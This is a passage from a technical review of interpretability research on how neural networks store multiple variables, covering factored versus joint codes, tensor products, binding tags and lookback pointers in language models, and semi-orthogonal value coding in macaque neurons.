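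Making the edit stronger doesn't help. Adding more than twice the difference pushes the four units for A = 2 above the old unit, but they rise together, so the largest unit no longer indicates the value of B.

Linear probes, however, would make the swap look successful. Adding up the units in each row of the table gives 0, 1 and 0, so a probe for A would show a clean change from 1 to 2. Adding up the columns gives 1, 0, 0 and 0, so a probe for B would show no change. Both probes would also be perfectly accurate on ordinary activations. Whether the swap works depends on whether later layers use sums like these or respond to particular combinations.

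No other choice of subspace can produce the intended activation exactly. The result of a swap for A can't depend on the source's value of B, so the projection must give the same result for all four units with the same value of A. The swap applies the same projection to the base, so the change it makes can't depend on the base's value of B either. But the intended change does depend on that value, because moving activity from unit (1, 1) to unit (2, 1) is a different change from moving it from (1, 2) to (2, 2).

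The problem grows with the number of values. If B has m values, the old unit keeps 1 − 1/m of its activity and the intended unit receives 1/m. With one unit for each combination of twelve months and twelve offsets, the interaction would account for 121/143 of the variance, or about 85%. The successful swaps in Llama's month calculations are evidence against this kind of storage at that point in the model, and much better evidence than an angle between subspaces would be.

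### Tensor products

The code with one unit per combination is a simple case of a scheme that Paul Smolensky proposed in 1990 to explain how a neural network could represent symbolic structures. Each structure consists of fillers in roles. In the sentence "cats chase dogs", the filler "cats" has the role of subject and the filler "dogs" has the role of object. Every filler has a vector f and every role has a vector r. The network combines them with the tensor product f ⊗ r, a table of numbers containing each entry of f multiplied by each entry of r. To represent the whole structure, it adds the tables together:

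M = f_cats ⊗ r_subject + f_chase ⊗ r_verb + f_dogs ⊗ r_object

*Learning to See Analogies* (2020) points out that the table is much larger than the vectors that go into it. For example, a filler vector with 100 numbers and a role vector with 20 give a table of 2,000 numbers.

To find the filler in a given role, a later layer can multiply M by a vector w whose dot product with that role's vector is 1 and with the others is 0. For the subject, this leaves f_cats · 1 + f_chase · 0 + f_dogs · 0 = f_cats. Smolensky calls this unbinding. It is exact if the role vectors are linearly independent, even if they aren't orthogonal. The vector w works like the one that ignores b in an oblique swap.

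Writing f̄ for the average filler and r̄ for the average role, the tensor product of one filler and one role splits as

f_i ⊗ r_j = f̄ ⊗ r̄ + (f_i − f̄) ⊗ r̄ + f̄ ⊗ (r_j − r̄) + (f_i − f̄) ⊗ (r_j − r̄)

The tensor product of a filler vector and a role vector can be split into four parts: a constant, a part that depends only on the filler, a part that depends only on the role, and an interaction between the two. If each filler and each role has a single unit of its own, the product has one unit per combination. If the filler vectors and the role vectors both average to zero, only the interaction remains. A researcher who averaged over roles to find a subspace for the filler would then find nothing, even though the layer represents every combination exactly.

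The same representation is factored if the variables are instead "the word in the subject role" and "the word in the object role", because M is a sum of one part for each. A claim that a network uses factored or joint storage is therefore incomplete unless it names the variables. Every principal angle between the subspaces for the subject word and the object word equals the angle between r_subject and r_object.

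McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks arrive at such representations without a designer. They fitted an equation of this form to a network's activations, with one extra linear map:

activation ≈ W(Σ f_i ⊗ r_i) + b

They then replaced the network's activation with the equation's output and checked whether the network's behaviour changed. It changed little or not at all in small networks trained to manipulate lists, and the approximation also held in seven language models. They tested GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language.

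The fitted vectors also worked for editing representations. Moving "clever" from the subject to the object in the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" made the network behave as if it had read "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". The equation also worked for pairs missing from the data used to fit it, such as "scientist" as a subject. This would be hard to explain if the network had an unrelated vector for each pair of word and role.

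However, a good fit does not show that every pair of variables interacts, because the equation includes factored storage as a special case. If each filler and role vector includes a constant entry, the table contains the filler and the role on their own as well as their products, and W can discard the products. The argument for an interaction comes from the tasks. A plain sum of fillers and roles would be the same for "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", so a network that distinguishes them must store more than that sum.

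### Nearly orthogonal parts in image models

In large pretrained models, the parts for different variables can be nearly orthogonal even when their sum leaves a lot unexplained. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) applied the additive split to several families of image models, including CLIP and DINO. One of their datasets contains simple shapes that vary in six ways: shape, orientation, horizontal position, vertical position, size and colour. For each value of each variable, they averaged the model's vectors over all images with that value. They then measured how well the sum of an image's six averages predicted its vector.

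The sum of the parts explained 40–60% of the variance across the datasets, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. Directions for different variables had an average cosine of only 0.09 to 0.12 (angles of 83 to 85 degrees), compared with 0.32 in a network with random weights. The parts were therefore close to orthogonal, but their sum left about half of the variance unexplained.

Uselis and colleagues computed these percentages on processed vectors. They first kept only the directions that linear probes for the variables use, then whitened the result so that weak directions counted as much as strong ones. Whitening prevents a few dominant directions from inflating the score, but it also means that the interaction could be a smaller share of the original variance.

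Uselis and colleagues trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations and tested them on others. The probes tended to be more accurate for models whose vectors were more additive, as measured by the share of explained variance.

They also prove a theorem about variables with two values. Suppose gradient descent trains linear classifiers on a permitted subset of the combinations. If the classifiers get the remaining combinations right and assign the same probabilities whichever subset is used, the activations must be a sum of one part per variable, with orthogonal directions for different variables. Conversely, activations with this structure are enough for this kind of generalisation.

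The network with directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6) shows why slanted directions cause trouble here. Let a and b be +1 or −1, and train a classifier for a on three combinations, leaving out a = +1, b = −1:

| a | b | Activation | In the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (1.8, 0.6) | Yes |
| −1 | +1 | (−0.2, 0.6) | Yes |
| −1 | −1 | (−1.8, −0.6) | Yes |
| +1 | −1 | (0.2, −0.6) | No |

Gradient descent on the usual loss for such a classifier approaches the boundary that is farthest from both classes. Here that boundary is the vertical line halfway between (1.8, 0.6) and (−0.2, 0.6), where the first coordinate is 0.8. The missing combination has a first coordinate of 0.2, so the classifier wrongly assigns it a = −1. If the two directions were perpendicular, the same procedure would put the boundary at zero and classify the missing combination correctly.

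Non-orthogonal storage contains all the information, and a classifier trained on all four combinations would work well. The theorem therefore suggests why orthogonal, factored storage might be useful when training data leave out many combinations. It does not show that networks must learn this kind of storage, because the theorem's conditions are strict and it treats the network's vectors as fixed.

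### Five hidden processes

Researchers can test the two kinds of storage more precisely if they design the data themselves. The experiments in *Transformers learn factored representations* use an artificial language generated by five hidden processes running in parallel. At each step, three of the processes emit one of 3 symbols and the other two emit one of 4. Each combination of symbols has its own token, which makes 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens. The transformer receives only these tokens and learns to predict the next one. The data has no labels showing which symbols a token stands for or how many processes there are.

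To predict well, the network has to keep track of what the tokens so far imply about the hidden state of each process. Consider a simpler case with two processes, each in state 0 or 1. If the first is in state 1 with probability p and the second with probability q, and the two are independent, the network could store this in two ways:

- Factored: the two numbers p and q.
- Joint: the probabilities of all four combinations, which are pq, p(1 − q), (1 − p)q and (1 − p)(1 − q).

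The joint version is the tensor product of (p, 1 − p) and (q, 1 − q). When both states are certain, it reduces to the code with one unit per combination. Here it contains no more information than the factored version, since its entries are all products of the factored version's entries, and p can be recovered from it as pq + p(1 − q). But it varies in three dimensions, while the factored version varies in only two.

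The difference is much larger with five processes. Each process has a state with three components, which vary in only two dimensions because of a constraint similar to probabilities adding up to 1. Factored storage therefore takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions, while joint storage takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Some of the joint dimensions vary very little, so 135 would be enough to capture 95% of the variance.

Before training, it took about 100 dimensions to capture 95% of the variance in the transformer's activations. The number fell below 10 early in training, then rose and settled at 11, close to the factored prediction and far from the joint one. However, the main transformer's residual stream had only 120 dimensions, too few for the full joint version. A larger transformer with 480 dimensions is a fairer test because it had enough room for either version, and it still used the factored one.

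The researchers then looked for a subspace for each process by varying its symbols while holding the other four processes fixed, subtracting the average for each fixed setting, and collecting the directions in which the activations moved. This procedure can detect interactions that averages would miss. In the code with one unit per combination, varying A at each fixed value of B gives 8 dimensions, and varying B at each fixed value of A gives 9. Together the two subspaces span only 11 dimensions, so they share 6, which are the dimensions of the interaction.

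In the trained transformer, the dimensions of the subspaces for the five processes added up to 14, and together the subspaces spanned 12 dimensions. This suggests that the processes share few directions and that there is little interaction, at least among the directions that account for 95% of the variance. Before training, the sum was far larger than the number of dimensions the subspaces spanned together.

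The numbers can match even when the subspaces are not orthogonal, contrary to the paper's claim. For example, two lines 60 degrees apart have one dimension each and span two together. The evidence for orthogonality comes instead from the overlap scores, which were substantial before training and then fell sharply for all ten pairs of processes. They fell only in the first two principal components of each subspace, as expected if each process uses two dimensions.

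Factored storage can also occur when the processes are related. In another experiment, the researchers arranged them in a chain, so that each process's behaviour depended on the symbols from the processes before it. This made the states correlated, but someone who had seen all the tokens could still track each process separately without losing information. The activations again settled at about 10 dimensions.

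Other types of network gave less tidy results. A simple recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and keeps a single vector as its memory, needed about 10 dimensions with 32 memory units and about 16 with 64. Both figures are still much closer to the number of dimensions needed for factored storage than to the number needed for joint storage.

### When separate storage loses information

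The researchers next changed the data to make factored storage a disadvantage. They replaced each token with a random one with probability ε, trying values of ε up to 0.5. Each real token carries information about all five processes, and the random ones carry none. Because the tokens aren't marked as real or random, the network's best estimates for the five processes become linked.

Storing a separate probability for each process can lose information about their combination. Suppose two processes each have two states, all four combinations are equally likely, and a token reveals both states half the time and is uniformly random otherwise. After seeing the token for (1, 1), a perfect observer gives that combination a probability of 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.25 = 0.625 and each of the other three 0.125. Each process on its own is in state 1 with probability 0.75. A network that stored only these two probabilities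 and treated the processes as independent would calculate 0.75 · 0.75 = 0.5625 for (1, 1), which is too low.

At every noise level ε, the transformer reduced its activations to about 10 dimensions within the first few hundred training steps. With ε up to 0.05, it then stayed close to the factored solution. With ε of 0.1 or more, it gradually used more dimensions and its predictions improved, but its activations still looked more like the factored prediction than the joint one.

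The paper concludes that transformers have a built-in preference for factored storage. The larger transformer's results without noise support this, because both kinds of storage would have allowed equally good predictions in that case. The order of learning in the noise experiments is weaker evidence, because a network that learned the most useful things first would also start with factored storage and expand later. Separate estimates for the five processes probably provide most of the improvement in prediction, and the links between the processes add a smaller correction.

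### From synthetic tokens to ordinary text

Researchers can calculate both predictions in advance for synthetic data, and 10 dimensions for separate parts is easy to distinguish from 242 for stored combinations. They can't do the same for English because they don't have a list of the hidden processes behind it. English also may not divide into parts that a reader can track separately. Large models represent far more features than they have dimensions, so they can't give each feature its own orthogonal subspace. The transformers in these experiments had only five processes to store, and 10 dimensions were enough to give each one an orthogonal subspace.

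*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) describes a more realistic test. While the language model Gemma 2 2B wrote ordinary-looking text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions at each token. The active direction usually stayed the same from one token to the next, but occasionally moved to a neighbour on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone. A linear probe on the transformer's activations explained 49% of the variation in an ideal observer's estimate of the active direction. The probe identified the correct direction 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer, which had access to the process that generated the text.

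This shows that a transformer can track a hidden variable in text that contains much else. But a model trained on text where the active direction jumped at random still reached 41%, so most of the score does not depend on learning the ring. The text had only one planted variable, so the experiment can't show whether a model would represent two such variables separately.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched a larger pretrained model, Gemma 2 9B, without planting any structure in it. If a model tracks the probabilities of three hidden states, its activations should fill a triangle, with each corner representing certainty about one state. Levinson grouped the features of a sparse autoencoder and found 13 groups with a triangle or a similar shape.

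A shape like this could also arise from separate features that happen to cover different regions, so Levinson tested whether a position inside the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Five of the 13 groups passed at least one version of this test, and none of three random groups did. Only one of the five also responded clearly when Levinson pushed the model towards a corner, scoring 0.42 compared with at most 0.36 for the random groups. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary. The tests examined one group at a time, so they don't show whether Gemma stores different hidden variables in separate or overlapping subspaces.

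### Positions stored by size

In all the factored examples so far, the variables have had different directions. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) describes small networks that appear to store several variables along the same directions and distinguish them by magnitude.

A decimal number works in a similar way. The digits 3, 7 and 2 fit in one dimension as 3.72 because each digit has its own scale. A reader can recover them in order by taking the largest part, 3, subtracting it, multiplying the rest by ten and repeating. The number is a sum of one part per digit, with no interaction between digits, so the storage is factored by the definition above. However, the subspaces for the three digits are identical, so their overlap is 1.

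A linear swap can't separate the digits of a number stored along a line. If the base is 3.72 and the source is 5.18, changing only the first digit should give 5.72, but swapping along the line gives 5.18, which changes all three digits. Adding 2 to the base would give the right result, but that requires knowing that the old digit is 3 and the new one is 5, and reading a digit from a number is not a linear operation.

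Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to read up to nine random tokens, chosen from 30 symbols, and then repeat them in order. The networks were GRUs, which use gates to control how much of each new input enters the memory, and they repeated 95–100% of sequences without a mistake. After the last token, the memory vector has to contain the whole sequence, and each variable is the token at one position.

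They compared three ways of changing the stored tokens. The first was a version of DAS that looked for a separate subspace for each position. The second looked for a subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens. The third added the difference between the vectors for the new and old tokens, scaled by an amount that depended on the position. The table shows the share of edits after which the network produced the intended sequence.

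| Units in memory | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Scaled token vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| 128 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.89 |
| 256 | 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| 512 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1,024 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |

The largest networks have a linear subspace for each position. Networks with 256 units have usable subspaces for pairs but mostly not for individual positions. They may store the two tokens of a pair jointly, which would suit the task because the network could match the token it has just produced to the first half of a pair and output the second half. However, the test for single positions was stricter because it usually changed several tokens at once, while the test for pairs changed only one. Swapping a pair's subspace also replaces everything inside it, so the result doesn't show whether the two tokens interact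 there.

In the smallest networks, only the scaled vectors worked. Csordás and colleagues noticed that the gates in these networks closed gradually as the sequence went on, so each new token entered the memory at a smaller scale than the one before. The first token therefore dominated the memory and determined the first output. The network then received that output as its next input and removed the first token's part from its memory, which left the second token as the largest. They call this an "onion representation" because the network peels off one layer at a time.

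The onion representation suits a small memory because it needs only 30 directions, one for each symbol. Giving each pairing of a symbol with one of the nine positions its own distinguishable direction would take 270, far more than the 48 or 64 units available.

The success of the scaled vectors is not enough to establish this explanation, since they also worked in large networks that have separate subspaces. The edit is also flexible because it learns a different scale for each unit. A token's direction can therefore change somewhat with its position, and the subspaces for different positions may not be identical. When Csordás and colleagues fixed the terms that let the scale adapt to the position, accuracy in the 64-unit networks fell from 87% to 21%.

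Their other tests strengthen the case. Even nonlinear probes failed to read the whole sequence at once from the 64-unit networks, but probes that read one token at a time and used each answer to find the next succeeded. DAS also found separate subspaces in networks of the same size that did not receive their own outputs as inputs, so the small number of units alone does not explain its failure.

An onion is practical only when the network needs the tokens in a fixed order, because it must remove the larger layers before it can read the smaller ones. Csordás and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that transformers could learn something similar, since transformers must also fit many features into a limited residual stream.

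## How a network records which value belongs to which item

A network that only has to repeat a list can rely on the order of the tokens. Many texts also require it to keep track of pairs. Suppose it reads that Ann lives in Paris and Bob in Rome, and adds everything into one activation, with people and cities in orthogonal subspaces:

h = f(Ann) + f(Bob) + g(Paris) + g(Rome)

The sum would be the same if Ann lived in Rome and Bob in Paris. A probe could recover all four names from h but not which person lives in which city, even if the subspaces are fully orthogonal. Psychologists call this the binding problem.

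A network could solve it in at least three ways:

- It could give each person's city a separate subspace, so that "Paris" for Ann lies along different directions from "Paris" for Bob.
- It could store the combination, for example as the tensor product of a person vector and a city vector.
- It could add a shared tag, such as "pair 1", to both Ann and Paris, and a different tag to Bob and Rome.

If representing a city takes 20 dimensions, storing the cities of eight people in separate subspaces takes 160. A later layer that has learned to read Ann's city also can't use the same directions to read Bob's. A tensor product takes many dimensions too. Tags need fewer, because all the cities can share one 20-dimensional code and the tag adds only a few more dimensions.

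However, tags don't help if the network adds everything into one vector. The sum would contain two people, two cities and two copies of each tag, so it would again be the same for both arrangements. Tags can work in a transformer because it keeps a separate vector for each token, so Paris and its tag are in one vector and Rome and its tag are in another.

### Exchanging the tags

Language models do use tags of this kind, as Feng and Steinhardt (2023) showed in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* Their main experiments used LLaMA 30B and short texts stating, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. The model then had to name the city where one of them lives. They proposed that the activations at a person's name e and at a country a are

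Γ_E(e, k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

Γ_A(a, k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here k is the number of the pair, starting from 0, and b_E(k) and b_A(k) are its binding vectors. The two vectors can point in different directions, so the shared number k links Alice to France. To answer a question about Alice, the model finds the country with the same number. Each activation is the sum of content and tag, with no interaction term, so storage at each token is factored.

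Feng and Steinhardt first replaced the whole activation for France with that of a country from another text. The model then assigned the new country to Alice and left Bob's unchanged. They also used the model's position encoding to move the activations past each other, which had little effect on the answers. The model therefore determines the pairing from the activations themselves rather than from their positions in the text.

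They then swapped only the tags. To do this, they averaged the difference between the second country's activation and the first's over many texts. The countries' contributions average out, leaving b_A(1) − b_A(0). Adding this difference to France's activation gives f_A(France) + b_A(1), which is France with Bob's tag. Subtracting it from Thailand's activation gives Thailand with Alice's tag. The table shows how often the model still answered according to the original text.

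| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries only | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People only | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Exchanging one set of tags reversed the pairing, and exchanging both sets restored it. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The term f_A(a) doesn't depend on k, so "the first person's country" and "the second person's country" use the same directions, each at its own token. Their overlap score would be 1, yet the model hardly ever confuses the two.

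### Tags in a continuous space

Vectors other than the ones the model normally uses can also work as tags. In LLaMA 13B, Feng and Steinhardt removed the difference between the tags of two pairs, which reduced accuracy to chance. They then gave the pairs new tags that were linear combinations of the model's own binding vectors. Accuracy stayed near 50% when the new tags were close together but was consistently high when they were far apart, even for combinations with negative weights. The binding vectors therefore seem to lie in a continuous subspace in which nearby vectors are hard for the model to distinguish.

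Tags also transferred between tasks. In texts with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt replaced the usual tags with ones estimated from other tasks. Accuracy was 0.88 with tags from the same task and 0.87 with tags from texts that listed all the people before any of the countries. It fell to 0.71 with tags from a task about coloured shapes and to 0.47 with tags from short biographies. Random vectors gave 0.31, about chance.

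Feng and Steinhardt found that every sufficiently large model they tested in the LLaMA and Pythia families used binding vectors, and that the exchanges worked better in larger models. But they also found a question-answering task in which the model used a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

### Tags that record order

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied what information the tags contain. They used texts that placed seven objects in seven boxes, for example coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H, and ended with an incomplete sentence such as "Box Z contains the". They then calculated the principal components of the activations of the box letters in these final sentences. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes lay along one direction in the order that the text mentioned them.

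Dai and colleagues then pushed the activation of the first box along this direction in equal steps. In one text, the model's answer changed from coffee to stone after one step and to map after two. The third step should have produced the fourth object, a coat, but the answer was still "map", and the fourth step changed it to the fifth object. They suggest that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a fixed step can stay within a range or jump over one. On average over many texts, each object's score peaked at roughly the expected number of steps.

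This is consistent with the earlier finding that positions hardly matter, because order of mention is different from token position. Dai and colleagues separated the two by adding filler words, which move a box to a later token without changing its place in the order. When Feng and Steinhardt moved the activations, they changed the vectors' positions but not the tags already in them.

A single number is not enough when each person has several attributes, as in a text stating that Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, the same three researchers, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), used each city's activation to predict two numbers, one for the person and one for the relation. They report that two to five dimensions at layer 15 of Llama3-8B-Instruct were enough to predict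 both well. The cities formed a rough grid, with people along one direction and relations along the other.

Interventions showed that the model uses this grid. When the interventions moved a city's activation across the grid, the model was most likely to answer with that city while the activation was in the correct cell. Larger disturbances within the subspace reduced accuracy more, while similar disturbances in a random subspace had little or no effect. Relations with similar meanings also lay close together, so the grid does not reflect order alone.

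They also tested whether texts about different subjects share one subspace. A subspace fitted to one subject often predicted the two numbers poorly for another, but the fit improved after they shifted the activations. They conclude that the subspaces for different subjects have a consistent structure. The improvement is weak evidence for this, because their formula uses a separate shift for each cell, which moves every cell's average to the right place almost automatically, whatever structure the second set of activations has. A single shift that worked for the whole grid would be stronger evidence.

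Models that process images appear to use location in a similar way. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (2025) describes "position IDs", which mark an object's features by the object's place in the image, regardless of what the object is. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces such ordering information mainly to the image encoder and, to a lesser extent, to the language model. Amplifying this information corrected binding errors on natural images.

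### How a model looks up a tagged item

A tag is useful only if the model can match a later token to it. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) traced this matching in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The model reads a story in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and then has to state what one of them believes a container holds.

In a process called a lookback, the model makes two copies of a tag. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to the information the model may need. The other, the pointer, moves to the token where the model has to answer. An attention head there compares the pointer with the addresses and copies the information from the best match.

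In one swap, Prakash and colleagues separated the pointer from the answer by copying the last token's activation from a source story into the original story. In the original, the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, which is the correct answer. In the source, the characters appear in the opposite order, the drinks are new, and the correct answer is tea, the first drink. When they copied the activation after layer 56, the model output "tea", so the activation contained the answer itself. Between layers 34 and 52, the same swap made the model output "beer", which is wrong for both stories. At those layers, the last token contained a pointer to the first drink, and the model used it to retrieve "beer" from the original story.

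The stories require two lookbacks. The model first uses the tags of the character and the container to find the number of the right drink, then uses that number to find the drink. Both tags reach the drink's token at about layers 33 to 38, so that token contains information about all three members of the group.

An attention head multiplies the pointer by its query matrix and the address by its key matrix before comparing them. The two copies therefore don't have to point in the same direction in the residual stream to match, and the angle between them there is a poor guide to whether they do.

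Tags also give a model an efficient way to handle changes. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the text then says that the contents are swapped. The model could rewrite both boxes' contents immediately, or leave the original activations unchanged and swap the tags when it is asked about a box. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) reports evidence that Gemma and Llama models swap the tags. When asked about Box R, the model changes the tag from R's to S's and retrieves the sock from where the text first mentions it.

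In Gemma 2 9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to answer with an accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.34 for random sets of the same size. One group of these heads seems to carry the pointer. Oh and Demberg replaced the group's attention pattern with one from a prompt in which the answer was in the other place. This raised the score of the object in that place in the original prompt by 6.79. In a control where the prompts differed only in their objects, the score of the other prompt's object rose by 0.26, so the heads were carrying a location and hardly any content. The tags were visible in both the queries and the keys of the relevant heads in Gemma, but mainly in the keys in Llama.

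### Long lists

Most of the early experiments used two or three pairs. With longer lists, order turns out to be an unreliable tag. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, compared three kinds of pointer that a model could use to answer "What does Tim love?":

- A positional pointer contains the number of Tim's pair.
- A lexical pointer contains the name "Tim" and finds the token that carries this name as its partner.
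- A reflexive pointer contains the identity of the answer, such as tea, and finds the token for tea in the text.

They designed pairs of texts for which each pointer leads to a different answer:

| Place | Original text | Source text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |

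The original question is about Tim, and the source question is about Ann. The researchers copied the last token's activation from the source into the original. A positional pointer would then lead to jam, the item in second place. A lexical pointer would lead to ale, which Ann loves in the original, and a reflexive pointer would lead to pie.

With 20 groups of items in Gemma 2 2B, the positional pointer accounted for nearly all answers at the beginning and end of the list but only about 20% in the middle. Many of the other answers came from neighbouring groups, as one would expect if the tags lie in a continuous space where neighbours are hard to tell apart. The model compensated with the other two pointers, relying mostly on the lexical pointer when the answer was the last item in its group and on the reflexive pointer when it was the first. This is consistent with attention only reaching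 backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the token for tea can carry Tim's name, but the token for Tim can't carry tea.

A reflexive pointer is easy to confuse with the answer itself. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues copied activations from source texts whose answer, such as "cod", did not appear in the original text. Copying the activation at the usual layer did not make the model answer "cod", because the pointer referred to a word that was not in the original text. Copying it one layer later did, because by then the activation contained the answer.

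The researchers combined the three pointers in a formula that predicts the model's average output. The formula scored 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.44 for a purely positional account and 0.50 for giving every item equal probability. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the positional account, which had to put all its probability on one group. A version that could spread probability over neighbouring groups, still without the other two pointers, averaged about 0.76. Order therefore explains much of the output, but combining an imprecise positional pointer with the two more precise pointers fits much better. The researchers found the same general pattern in nine models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters.

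The balance can change with the text and the model. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues inserted filler sentences between the groups, the lexical pointer weakened and the positional pointer became less precise. *Shifting Mechanisms* (2026) measures the balance as the number of positional answers divided by the number of lexical and reflexive answers, and studies how it depends on a model's position encoding.

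These results revise the idea of a tag that is independent of content. A lexical pointer works because the token for tea carries the name of its partner, Tim, which serves as the tag. The token must therefore hold both its own content and Tim's name without mixing them up.

### Separate subspaces on one token

In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) studied how one token holds information about two people. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with one of 15 traits, such as "brave" or "organized". They trained a probe on the activations at the ends of sentences to predict the traits of all the characters described so far. The probe had several sets of weights, which they call slots, and learned which slot to use for each character.

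One slot specialised in the character being described and another in the previous character. The correlation between their weights was only 0.11, and Bogdan and Lindsey describe the slots as largely orthogonal. They are not completely unrelated, since random weights in a space of this size would usually have a correlation below 0.02. The correlation also describes the directions the probe reads from, which could be nearly orthogonal even if the model does not write the two traits along orthogonal directions. The probe had to recover both traits from the same activation, so training rewarded weights that ignore the other character's trait.

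The model used the slot for the previous character to answer questions about who came after Alice in the list or whether two neighbouring characters had conflicting traits. It did not appear to use the slot to answer "Is anyone in the story tall?", although a probe could find the answer there. For such questions, the model instead used the tokens that described the character.

Some sentences make it hard to avoid storing two pairs on one token. In "Alice prepares, and Bob consumes food", the word "food" belongs to both verbs. Bogdan and Lindsey gave models two such sentences and asked what Bob prepares. The open-weight models they tested performed near chance, while newer models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, could answer correctly. Bogdan and Lindsey infer that the newer models may have better ways of binding.

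### Left and right offers in the macaque brain

A brain area has no separate vector for each word or object. If the same neurons represent two items at once, adding tags is not enough to preserve which value belongs to which item. Johnston, Fine and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in macaque neurons in *Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization*.

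Six monkeys chose between two gambles for juice. The offers appeared one at a time, one on the left of a screen and one on the right, and the monkey then looked at the one it wanted. To choose well, it had to remember which value was on which side. The researchers analysed 929 neurons from five brain areas involved in reward. In 10 to 19% of the neurons in each area, an interaction between value and side best explained the response.

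For each side, Johnston and colleagues estimated the direction in which the activity of all the neurons changed as the offer's value rose. The left and right directions would be the same, apart from noise, if the brain used a single code for value, and orthogonal if it used entirely separate codes. In all five areas, the correlation between the directions was lower than noise alone could explain, but it was above zero in every area except the posterior cingulate cortex. They call such directions semi-orthogonal.

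A simple calculation shows what this arrangement offers. Suppose each direction has a shared part c and a part specific to its side, with all three parts at right angles:

v_left = c + s_left

v_right = c + s_right

If the specific parts are equally long, the correlation between the two directions is |c|² / (|c|² + |s|²), where |c| is the length of the shared part and |s| is the length of each specific part. If a high value is 1, a low value is 0, and the activity is the sum of the two offers' contributions, then a high offer on the left and a low one on the right give v_left, and the reverse arrangement gives v_right. These two patterns differ by s_left − s_right because the shared part cancels, so only the specific parts distinguish which value belongs to which side.

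The shared part allows generalisation. A reader trained to detect high values on the left measures activity along v_left. When the value on the right rises, its reading changes in proportion to v_left·v_right, which equals |c|². The table gives both quantities when v_left and v_right have length one.

| Correlation | Angle | Distance between the two pairings | Response of a left-trained reader to the right offer |
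|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90° | 1.41 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 76° | 1.22 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 41° | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0° | 0 | 1 |

More orthogonal directions make the brain less likely to match a value to the wrong item, but they also make it harder to apply what it has learned on one side to the other. At a correlation of 0.5, the brain can still bind values to items and transfer learning between sides fairly well.

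Johnston and colleagues' theory has the same structure. It divides the distances between activity patterns into a linear part, corresponding to a common code for value, and a nonlinear part, corresponding to the specific components. The rate of binding errors depends only on the nonlinear part. Generalisation errors become rarer as the linear part grows and more common as the nonlinear part grows. A highly correlated code can still bind reliably if its nonlinear part is large compared with the noise, so the angle alone does not determine how often errors occur.

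In the recordings, the linear part was significant in all five areas and the nonlinear part in all except the ventral striatum. The theory therefore predicts fewer binding errors than chance in four areas and successful generalisation in all five. A classifier trained on offers on the left and tested on offers on the right made almost exactly the predicted number of errors. The researchers did not directly test the predicted binding errors.

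The offers also appeared at different times. While the monkey viewed the second offer, the directions encoding that offer's value and the remembered value of the first were not significantly correlated. Johnston and colleagues suggest that full separation might help the monkey compare the two values, but they did not test this.

### Does the geometry affect choices?

If overlap causes binding errors, monkeys should make worse choices when the left and right directions are more alike. An earlier version of the study, *Subspace orthogonalization as a mechanism for binding values to space* (2023), tested this across recording sessions in three brain areas. In the delay after an offer, monkeys chose the worse offer more often in sessions where the directions were more correlated. The relation was weak, with r = 0.21 in the orbitofrontal cortex, 0.15 in the pregenual cingulate and 0.18 in the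 posterior cingulate, so overlap explained about 2 to 4% of the variation. The relation was not significant while the offer was on the screen.

The later version compares good and bad choices within sessions. Johnston and colleagues trained a decoder to tell from neural activity whether the left or the right offer was better. When the monkey chose the worse offer, the decoder was less accurate in the orbitofrontal and posterior cingulate cortex, but the drop was not significant in the pregenual cingulate. A decoder for whether the first or second offer was better showed no such drop. They interpret this as a sign that the monkey's brain had assigned the values to the wrong sides.

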